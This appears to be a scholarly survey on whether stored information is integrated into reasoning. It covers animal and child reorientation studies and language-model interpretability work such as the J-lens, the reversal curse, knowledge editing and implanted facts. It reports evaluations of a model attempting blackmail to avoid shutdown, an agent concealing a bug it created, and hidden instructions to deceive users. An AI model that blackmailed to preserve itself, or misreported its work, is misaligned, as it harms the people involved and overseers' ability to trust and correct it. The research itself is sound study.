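The last body of evidence includes animals, which can't report anything. In the 1980s, Ken Cheng hid food for rats in a rectangular enclosure and then disoriented them so that they lost track of which way they had turned. They had to use the enclosure itself to work out where the food was.

The shape of a rectangle narrows the food's location to two corners. If the food is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner looks the same. A rat needs something else, such as a wall of a different color, to tell them apart. But Cheng's rats often went to the wrong one, as if they had noticed only the shape. According to *The role of learning and environmental geometry in landmark-based spatial reorientation*, Cheng and the psychologist C. R. Gallistel proposed that animals have a special-purpose system that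 uses only shape to find their bearings, and that they learn about landmarks later, through experience.

Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke found the same pattern in young children. Their room was 4 by 6.25 feet, with three white walls and one blue one, according to *The Developmental Trajectories of Children’s Reorientation to Global and Local Properties*. The researchers hid a toy in a corner while the child watched, then disoriented the child. Children searched equally often in the correct corner and the opposite one, although they could have used the blue wall to tell the two apart. *The hippocampus is not a geometric module* reports that adults use both the room's shape and the other cues.

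Lee, Winkler-Rhoades and Spelke (2012), in *Spontaneous Reorientation Is Guided by Perceived Surface Distance, Not by Image Matching*, concluded that children reorient themselves by how far away the surfaces around them seem to be. They tested this in spaces where they could vary the impression of depth. Their finding is evidence against a rival explanation, that children ignore the shape of the room and simply turn until the view matches a picture they remember.

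The more serious challenge is that children sometimes use the colored wall. In a room of 8 by 12 feet, which has almost four times the floor area of the small room, they used it to choose the right corner. Researchers have also found disoriented animals of various species using landmarks together with shape. A system that could never receive information about color should ignore it in a room of any size. Defenders can reply that children in the larger room first find their bearings from the shape and then use the wall in a separate step. But they must still explain why children don't take this second step in the small room.

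In these experiments, the children failed to use the blue wall's color when looking for the toy, though they could presumably have said that the wall was blue and reasoned about it if asked. This is evidence for encapsulation, and it doesn't suggest that they lacked a belief about the wall. To find out whether the system's knowledge of the room's shape is also isolated, we would have to test whether children and rats can use that knowledge for anything other than finding their way.

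### How could we test isolation directly?

Suppose a patient with blindsight guesses correctly 80 percent of the time whether an X or an O is in the blind area. To test whether the patient can reason with this information, we could tell them before a trial that an X means the museum is closed today. After showing the letter, we would ask whether a tourist who plans to visit the museum should make other plans. If the patient can reason from what guides the guess, and the reasoning is easy, they should be right about 80 percent of the time on this question too. If they can't, they should be right about half the time.

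The premise would have to change from trial to trial. If X always meant that the museum was closed, the patient could learn to say yes whenever an X appeared, just as the amnesic patients learned to pick an object from a pair. We also shouldn't tell the patient which answers were right, since this could train a new response to the letter.

We would also need to ask the patient the same questions about a letter on the sighted side, made faint enough that they also guess it correctly 80 percent of the time. If they did badly on both sides, the questions might be too hard, or weak information might be difficult to reason with. We could attribute the poor answers to isolation only if they did much worse on the blind side.

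Phillips's explanation of the striped-patch experiment suggests that a patient who doesn't believe there is a letter may ignore it when thinking about the museum. We should therefore also require an answer on every trial and say that a guess is fine, as experimenters do when they ask about the letter itself.

This creates a different problem, because the patient may silently guess "X" and then reason from the guess. From a right answer, we would then learn only that they can form a new belief by noticing what they are inclined to say. We could make silent guessing harder by giving them little time to answer or having them repeat an unrelated word aloud, but it would be hard to rule out, so we would learn more from a failure than from a success.

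Testing the patient with one kind of question would not be enough to show that the isolation was structural, because people sometimes fail to combine ordinary beliefs too. The patient would have to fail to combine the knowledge with many unrelated premises, even with hints or extra time.

Psychologists can test whether animals combine what they have learned with what they want. They train a rat to get some food and then, in a different place, make that food unpleasant to it. If the rat knows where the food is in the way Evans's man knows that his food is poisonous, it should stop going there. If it keeps running to the same corner for food it now refuses to eat, what it learned probably guides little besides its running.

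## Do language models separate reportable from automatic processing?

We could test whether a patient can reason with the information that guides a guess by changing only that information in the brain and seeing which of the patient's conclusions change. Nobody can do this with a patient, but researchers can do it with a language model. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described many such experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, most of them on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that a small share of what the model represents is available both for report and for several kinds of reasoning, and that the model can do a good deal without using that share.

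*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects three assessments of these results that Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the experiments. Patrick Butlin and his three co-authors write for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might be conscious. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models. All of them think the finding is important, but they have different doubts about how far it extends.

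### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues started from what a model can report. They looked for representations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, whether or not it actually does so.

A change to the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer stream at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the effect. We can then describe the effect with a *Jacobian*, a matrix that lists how fast each number in the final stream changes with each number in the earlier one.

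A Jacobian for a single text reflects what the model happens to be doing there. If the text asks how many letters a country's name has, strengthening the representation of France may make "six" more likely, but it won't do so in most texts. To remove such effects, the researchers averaged the Jacobians over the positions in a thousand texts. For layer ℓ, this gives

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

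where h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the final-layer stream at the same or a later position t′, and E stands for the average.

To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the result as if it had come from the final layer, where the matrix W turns the stream into token scores:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers in the model's usual way, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of the tokens that this activation would make the model more likely to produce in an average context. The researchers call this method the *Jacobian lens*, or *J-lens*. Each row of W J_ℓ, called a *J-lens vector*, is a direction in the stream that corresponds to one token.

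An older method, the *logit lens*, applies W to intermediate layers without J_ℓ. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones, because the model represents information differently across layers. Another, the *tuned lens*, is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, so it often shows the answer and misses the steps leading to it. On one question that required the model to identify Mars and then its color, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from well before the halfway point.

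### A small part of the model's activity

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so with enough J-lens vectors we could reconstruct any activation. The researchers therefore define the *J-space* as everything one can build by adding a few J-lens vectors in positive amounts, usually no more than 25. They chose this number because about 25 vectors typically contribute more to an activation in the middle layers than random directions would. These vectors account for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, so most of the model's computation lies outside the J-space.

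The 25 vectors don't each represent a separate thought. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens showed only about six of the words at any point in the text, and one or two in any single layer. When every word on the list was an animal, the lens soon showed nearly all 80 animals, including ones the model hadn't read yet. The model was probably representing the category, which the lens could display only as individual animals.

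The J-lens shows little that makes sense in the first third of the model's layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token. The researchers call the layers in between the "workspace", after global workspace theory.

### Changing what the model reports

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the amounts of the soccer and rugby vectors in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

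This result is close to guaranteed, because the researchers chose these vectors for their effect on the model's output. A more interesting question is whether other parts of the model's representation of rugby would have worked as well. To find out, they recorded the model's activations as it was about to describe a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a part outside it, and scaled both to the same strength. Replacing one concept's inside part with another's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the outside parts.

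This shows that a large change to the activations outside the J-space can leave the report unchanged, while a change of the same size inside the J-space often changes it. It doesn't mean that the model can't report 93 percent of what it knows about rugby, because the outside part may contain a lot besides the concept.

A J-lens vector also does more than push the model toward a word. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and they added the vector for "lightning" to this message. The model produced the word only when it named the planted thought, not at the start of its reply.

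### Changing the steps in its reasoning

The J-space would be of little interest here if it only controlled what the model reports, because Stich's criterion for integration requires that a state also contribute to conclusions.

When the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-lens, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider vector for the ant vector changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that require an unspoken step like this, such swaps made Sonnet 4.5 give the answer that fits the new concept 70 percent of the time.

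The researchers then represented the unspoken concept in a way that didn't depend on the lens. They averaged the model's activations over questions that hint at the same concept with different clues, and again split the result into parts inside and outside the J-space. On 90 questions, they compared how often each kind of swap produced the answer that fits the new concept:

| What they swapped | New answer |
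|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part of the averaged activations inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

Stich and Block left open how to tell whether a state leads to a conclusion directly or only by causing some other state. The last row helps with this problem because the researchers could block the indirect route. When they did, most of the outside part's effect disappeared, which suggests that it had worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

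Nanda considers another explanation of the swaps but thinks it is unlikely for Sonnet. The model might represent Paris as roughly the sum of France and a general "capital city" direction. It could then answer a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne without taking two steps, by working out in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer is a capital, and adding the two together. If the vectors for the unspoken concept and the answer both stood for something like Frenchness, swapping either one should work at the same depth. But swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in Sonnet's layers than swapping the answer.

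The researchers also checked whether many processes can use the same representation. They replaced the representation of France with that of China in prompts that asked for the country's capital, main language or continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. They did the same for months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers.

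The swaps failed mostly where the original concept was weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the vectors for number words. For countries, at least, one representation can contribute to several conclusions. This shows some integration, but a handful of facts about a country is a narrow range compared with Stich's "almost any other belief".

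### A passage in Spanish

The most relevant experiments compare tasks that need the same information. In one, the researchers gave the model a short Spanish passage that never named its language, and a question or instruction. They swapped the vectors for Spanish and French at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Usual response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
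| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, they inserted a French sentence into the passage. A model that relied on the swapped information should have had trouble detecting that sentence, because it would have treated the rest of the passage as French too. Across eight passages, answers to questions like the first four matched the swapped information on essentially every trial, while performance on the last two tasks was largely unaffected.

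The model evidently had information that kept its writing in Spanish, but this information did not reach the wrong answers, which it would have corrected. Similarly, typists who learn that two keys have changed places keep typing as if they hadn't. In both cases, changing what the system reports leaves a practised skill unchanged.

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, but the swap shows that the model wasn't using this representation to write Spanish. Someone who read only the lens might have concluded that it was. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question, so the model could still draw on the unaltered passage when continuing it. The J-space may therefore have played some part while the model was reading.

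### Counting without numbers

A model that continues a text with lines of roughly equal length has to start new lines in the right places. To do this, it must track how many characters the current line contains, which is harder because it reads tokens rather than characters.

The researchers gave the model passages like this and asked it to continue them. It broke the lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When they asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one such passage, and the model answered 46. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", for forty-six, and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to produce a number.

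They then exchanged every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The answers changed to 65 and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The model could place the breaks correctly without any numbers in the J-space. Their failure to move is weak evidence by itself, since there were no numbers there to exchange. The pattern was the same across 11 passages.

The count that governs the line breaks is much like the states Stich described. It carries information and affects behavior, but it doesn't seem to be in the form the model uses for report and reasoning. Of his examples, it is closer to retinal disparity than to a stored rule of grammar, because the model computes it anew for each line.

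But asking the model a question is enough to bring a count into the J-space, whereas no question makes a viewer aware of the disparity between the images in their two eyes. So the count's isolation looks temporary rather than structural. This assumes that the model reports the same count that governs the line breaks. It may instead work out the line's length again when asked, as a typist finds the N key by moving a finger. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified how information gets into the J-space. One could test whether the counts are the same by altering whatever governs the line breaks and checking whether the reported number changes too.

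A model's method of calculation may be a better example of structural isolation than the results. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work from the same group in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

Other experiments suggest that the J-space and the rest of the model can change independently. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens ranking, but the output of a probe for the programming language, with its J-space part removed, barely changed. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly affected a probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

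### Removing the J-space

To see what a model can do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position from the activations over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any token the model was about to produce, so that they wouldn't simply prevent it from giving its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, but the model's predictions of the next word in ordinary text changed much less.

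The researchers also tested the model on 14 standard tasks with J-space content removed. It still classified the sentiment of a text, judged whether sentences were grammatical, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But it became worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, summarizing, translating, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. The removal also harmed its answers to math problems much less when it could write out the steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

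This division doesn't quite match what we would normally call automatic. The model could still answer multiple-choice exam questions but did much worse at trivia questions, although simple recall is often enough for both. The researchers suggest that we could define a model's automatic tasks as the ones that don't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be true by definition. They admit they can't predict which tasks will need it. The experiments with Spanish and line breaks are better at avoiding this problem, because we can tell writing fluently apart from answering a question before we know the result.

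Another experiment resembles the test in which the blindsight patient G.Y. often chose a patch's location even when asked where it was not. The researchers gave the model a sentence that implied France without naming it, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. On 63 such items, when they removed the vector for the implied concept from the earlier workspace layers, the model could still name the concept. But when asked for a different one, it gave the implied concept anyway about five times as often as before. The model seems to need the J-space to do something unusual with the information, but not to give the obvious response.

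### What the model leaves unsaid

A representation can be available for report without the model reporting it. In one experiment, researchers identified which of two options the model preferred, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other one. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens right afterward, yet in 88 percent of cases the model argued for the option it had not preferred.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 handled email for a company and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The J-lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 71 percent of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. It did not attempt blackmail in any run. When the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "simulation", the model called the situation a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted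 blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognizing the test had helped keep the model from blackmail. Nanda points out that removing the vectors may only have stopped the model from writing these words, which would change what it wrote next. He still expects some real effect.

Removing J-space content also made the model's descriptions of its own experience more mechanical, though they remained fluent. Its descriptions of the experience of someone opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance changed in the same way, so the removal seems to affect how the model describes experience in general, and the result doesn't show whether the model has any experience itself.

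If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers tested this idea with *counterfactual reflection training*. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with reflections based on a set of ethical principles. They didn't train it to do the tasks. Afterward, they tested it without interrupting it to ask for reflections.

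In one test, the model had to summarize its progress after a transcript in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. On a scale from 0 (admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model. In a second test, the model had hidden instructions to mislead users. Training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing similar vectors undid only part of the improvement.

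The first test supports the link between what a model is disposed to say and what it does silently. Nanda doesn't think the training's success is much evidence for the J-space, because other theories of how language models work could have led someone to try it. The effect of removing the vectors is more specific evidence, although other theories might explain that too.

### A set, a stream or a workspace?

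The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, which affects how we interpret these results. For example, it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". The researchers tried to get around this by collecting contexts in which a longer word comes next and finding a direction that distinguishes those contexts from others. They used such directions to exchange Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German.

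A harder problem is that the lens gives only a list of words. "Dog", "cat" and "chase" could appear whether the dog was chasing the cat or the cat was chasing the dog. A belief has to distinguish these, so the lens can show at most some of the concepts that a belief would involve.

The lens may also make the J-space look more unified than it is. Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

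- Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning (a *privileged set*).
- These representations form a cohesive whole, for example because they share mechanisms or compete with one another for entry (a *privileged stream*).
- This stream also connects specialized modules and broadcasts its contents to all of them (a *workspace* in the full sense of the theory).

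They think the experiments strongly support the first claim. They are less sure of the second, because the model might use one group of representations for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with little connection between them. Even then, every J-lens vector would affect many later processes, because the method selects vectors for their influence on the model's output.

The paper has some evidence for shared mechanisms. Transformers use components called attention heads to move information between positions in a text. About 1 percent of the heads in the workspace layers seem to specialize in copying J-space content. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model reported a planted thought 9 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because these heads might carry only fragments of the J-space.

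On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. Their experiments mostly test what the rest of the model can access from a process, not what information the process itself can access. The Spanish passage is a partial exception, because the J-space's representation of the language didn't affect the model's writing. But a process that doesn't use one piece of information may still be able to use others, so this is far from showing a Fodorian module.

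Dehaene and Naccache stress several differences between the J-space and the workspace they think humans have:

- The brain keeps information in its workspace by passing signals around in loops. A language model has no such loops within a forward pass, although later layers, and the tokens it writes and rereads, may do some of the same work.
- They expect the human workspace to depend on particular neurons with long connections. The J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents.
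- A person's workspace holds very little at once, while the J-space may hold several ideas across its layers.
- The model has no body, and it doesn't store lasting memories of its conversations.

They also noted in their first draft that nobody had shown ignition, the all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The researchers then fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. The parts of the activations outside the J-space also did this, but somewhat later and less sharply.

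Most of these differences matter more for whether the model is conscious than for whether it can reason with what it represents. For the second question, the privileged set is enough for now, because a representation can contribute to many conclusions even if it doesn't belong to a single stream.

### Does it hold in another model?

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They needed only 25 short texts to calculate the J-lens. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, but the results on the details were mixed.

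The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, both for reading concepts and for changing the model's answers. Telling the model to keep something in mind had a moderate effect on the J-lens, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. The experiments on planning a rhyme and on arithmetic failed.

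The results are therefore weakest for multi-step reasoning, which matters most for inferential integration. Nanda suggests that the failures may come from mistakes in the experiments or the limits of a weaker model, and that the two-step questions Qwen could answer may have been too easy. He considered that Qwen might just add "French" to "capital city", in which case it wouldn't need the unspoken step. These explanations are plausible, but the best evidence for reasoning through the J-space still comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

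The team's new finding was that, in ambiguous sentences, the lens sometimes showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean?" Pushing the activations away from these tokens made Qwen less likely to notice puns or to keep a rhyming poem in rhyme. Nanda considers this result preliminary because such steering may just disrupt the model.

### Passing on an answer or working it out

When one part of a network sends a message to another and the second part produces the right answer, the message may already have contained the answer, or the second part may have combined the message with information stored there. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, devised a test to distinguish these cases. Cutting the connection can't distinguish them because it would cause errors in both.

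In the main example, one module stores who is holding each object and another stores where each person is. The question is "Where is the football?" Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The experimenters insert the first module's message from a different situation, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the message has no effect on the second module, the answer should be "room". If the second module passes on an answer contained in the message, it should be "kitchen". If the message carries only the fact that Bill has the football, and the second module retrieves his location from its own memory, the answer should be "hospital".

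He and Wu first tried this on small networks they had built to work in one way or the other, and it classified them correctly every time. They then tested four small language models whose modules could communicate only through a workspace. After they inserted the message, the models gave the combined answer ("hospital" in the example) in 97 percent of cases, up from 0.4 percent. The message worked by changing which record the second module looked up.

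Having a workspace didn't guarantee this result. Two other models had the same design and differed only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question correctly with the workspace and failed without it, but one relayed answers and the other combined information. In another pair of models, a single module could read all the records, and inserting a different message changed none of 2,048 answers.

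He and Wu haven't applied the test to the J-space, which they call a natural next target. The swap from France to China already rules out the simplest kind of relay, since the same change led to different answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But "China" is closely associated with all those answers, and its vector might carry some of them. The football example avoids this problem because nothing about the name "Bill" suggests a hospital.

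One could give a large model a story with arbitrary facts of this kind and ask where the football is. If replacing Jeff with Bill in the J-space changed the answer from "room" to "hospital", the model would have combined the new name with a fact it had just read. The replacement would show the kind of integration Stich described only if it also changed the model's answers to questions that have little to do with where people are, such as who will miss dinner or whose fingerprints are on the ball.

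## When do language models fail to use what they have stored?

Most of the J-space experiments changed information that the model was already using to answer a question. But a model can fail to use a fact stored in its weights even when the answer depends on it. Sometimes the wording of the question doesn't lead the model to retrieve the fact, or the model retrieves it in a form that the next step of the computation can't use. Only some of these failures resemble the isolation that Stich described, because a fact that the model hasn't retrieved couldn't have combined with anything.

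### Recall in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models (that is, trained them further after their main training) on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In some facts the name always came before the description, and in others the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but never in the opposite order. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could then answer many questions that followed the order it had seen, but almost none that reversed it:

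| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. The same pattern was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given those parents, it could name the child only 33 percent of the time.

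A model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the models did not lack the logic. Like Jack, who can say where Beatrice Ogden lives but not who lives in her apartment, they could recall a fact in only one direction, but they had this trouble with nearly every fact they learned by fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", and that a fair test has to use the proper inverse, such as "son" for "mother".

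Later work has made it less likely that the reversal curse is a basic limit of models that predict text from left to right, as it first appeared to be. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in a text, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. They think the problem persists in large models because most facts are rare, so even trillions of words may contain a given fact in only one order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised an ordinary left-to-right model's score from near zero to 50 percent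 by changing only its fine-tuning data.

A language model that can get from A to B and from B to A may have stored two separate facts instead of one that it can use both ways. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide words and have the model restore them. Models learned to get from B to A only if training had required them to predict A. Probes and distances between activations suggested that the models had stored "A to B" and "B to A" as separate entries. If so, these models pass the reversal test by using two entries, where a person would have one belief. One could check this by editing one direction and seeing whether the other changes.

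### Reciting without being able to answer

A model can also memorize a text word for word without being able to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts in the same order, including a birth date, a university and an employer. The models learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

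The models answered only 9.7 percent of these questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, which came straight after the name in every biography. But when the training data contained five biographies of each person, with different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In models that had seen one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. In models that had seen five varied biographies per person, a probe could predict it almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared. The single-biography models had apparently learned something like "whoever was born on this date and studied communications at MIT works at Meta", rather than that Anya Forger works at Meta. The question mentions only her name, so it lacks the other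 details these models need to recall her employer.

This is a bit like having to sing a song from the beginning to find out what comes in the third verse. The information is hard to retrieve, but nothing suggests that a model couldn't reason about Anya's employer, and combine that fact with others, after reciting her biography, since the name "Meta" would then be in its context.

Larger models, more repetition and different ways of fine-tuning didn't fix the problem in these experiments, but varying the biographies did. Varying some people's biographies even helped with people whose own biographies didn't vary, which suggests that the models learned a general way of storing facts under people's names. Text on the web describes well-known people in many ways, which may be why large models can answer questions about them. But recall remains a problem even for recent models, as Calderon and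 colleagues found with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

### Combining two facts silently

A language model that can recall each of two facts when asked may still be unable to answer a *two-hop* question, in which the first fact determines which second fact to look up. For example, to answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the model has to identify Russ's spouse and then recall where that person was born.

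In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on such facts about invented characters. For 450 couples, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the skill. For another 243 couples, it included only the separate facts. The models recalled the facts about these 243 couples perfectly. They answered most of the two-hop questions about them correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they could not.

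The result changed with how the model had acquired the facts:

| Source of the two facts | Two-hop answers without written steps |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | No better than chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Better than chance |
| The prompt | Better than chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from the model's original training | About 20% correct |

In the experiments behind the last row, the researchers taught a model facts such as a fictional person's favorite programming language being Scala, then asked when that language came out. The model knew roughly 65 percent of the second facts, such as Scala's release date, so it combined the two facts in just under a third of the cases where it could have. No text on the web could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts itself. The same-document result is less clear,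 because the training may have linked Russ directly to his wife's birthplace.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that two newly learned facts were so much harder to combine because a model represents "Hay" differently when it is about to say the name than when it has just read it. Learning that Russ's wife is Hay produces a representation suited to saying "Hay", which may not work as the starting point for looking up where Hay was born. The order in which the facts are stored doesn't seem to explain the failure on its own. Within a forward pass, a model can look up the second fact only if it is stored in a later layer than the first, but if the order were random and nothing else were wrong, the models should have succeeded about half the time. The models also failed when the researchers forced the first facts into early layers and the second into later ones.

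Real facts are harder to test because a model may have seen the beginning and end of the chain together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions where this might have happened. The best models combined the facts 80 percent of the time when the unspoken step was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year. One question with a year as the unspoken step was which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

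Frontier models have become much better at silently combining facts, though their ability is still limited. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten questions right on a set of two-hop questions designed to rule out shortcuts. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got about 60 percent of them right, and about a third of the three-hop questions. GPT-6 Astra can often answer newly invented questions with four or five steps, but it still fails on some that people who know the facts could work out in a minute or two.

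### The wrong form of the right fact

The suspicion of Balesni and colleagues has since received strong support from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a study of *knowledge editing*, which changes particular facts in a trained model. After fine-tuning taught three models new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, the models stated those facts correctly almost every time. But they were right only about 30 percent of the time on 213 questions that required a further step, such as naming the head of state of the person's country. Before the edits, the same models correctly answered 51 to 54 percent of the corresponding questions from their own knowledge. In 25 to 56 percent of their errors, the edited models gave the new fact itself as the answer, for example "Japan" when asked for the head of state.

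Shi looked at the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of". In one model, near the layer where the second step finishes using this phrase, the activation was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 percent of questions before the edit and only 38 percent afterward. Training had taught the model to output "Japan", but the part of the network that looks up heads of state still mostly received an activation closer to the old country.

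Shi confirmed this by taking the original model's activation for the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence and putting it at the end of the phrase, leaving everything else unchanged. For one model, which Shi had edited in several ways, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from between 21 and 28 percent to about 55 percent. Inserting the activation for an unrelated country didn't help. The second step therefore still worked when given the right input.

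This suggests a way to edit facts better. Shi added a term to the usual training objective that penalizes the distance between two activations:

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

Here h_t(d(s)) is the edited model's activation at layer t after a description such as "the country of citizenship of s", and e_t(o) is the original model's activation after reading the new answer, o. A second term keeps the activations for other people's countries unchanged. With both terms, the models answered 62 to 71 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, although the training included no two-hop examples. They had answered fewer correctly with their original knowledge.

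Mark Richard's point about Twain and Clemens applies here, because an edited model seems to have "Japan" in a form it can say but not in a form it can use to look things up. Writing "Japan" down gets around this because the word then enters the first layer in the form the lookup can use.

Fine-tuning also made one of the models forget unrelated facts. It kept only 42 percent of its correct answers to questions about the same relation for other people. Someone who learns that a friend has become Japanese doesn't start getting other people's nationalities wrong. Shi's method raised the figure to 66 percent, but people's beliefs are normally much more stable than that.

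### How deeply can training implant a fact?

A model may need more than a few rewordings of a fact to integrate it. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers have a language model write many documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, that take an invented fact for granted, and then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fact affected answers to questions several steps removed from it (generality), whether the model stuck to it when challenged or told to examine it critically (robustness), and whether probes that separate true from false statements gave similar results for the fact and the model's other knowledge (internal similarity).

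By these measures, the method often worked, while prompting and direct edits to the weights did not. It worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world. Models gave up these claims more easily and represented them differently from what they had already learned. We would expect something similar of anything that has beliefs, since a claim that conflicts with many other beliefs should be harder to accept.

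Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly mattered much more than whether they looked realistic. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made little difference. A careful reader would give more weight to a good source, and models can learn to do this too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources after training on examples that confirmed what those sources said.

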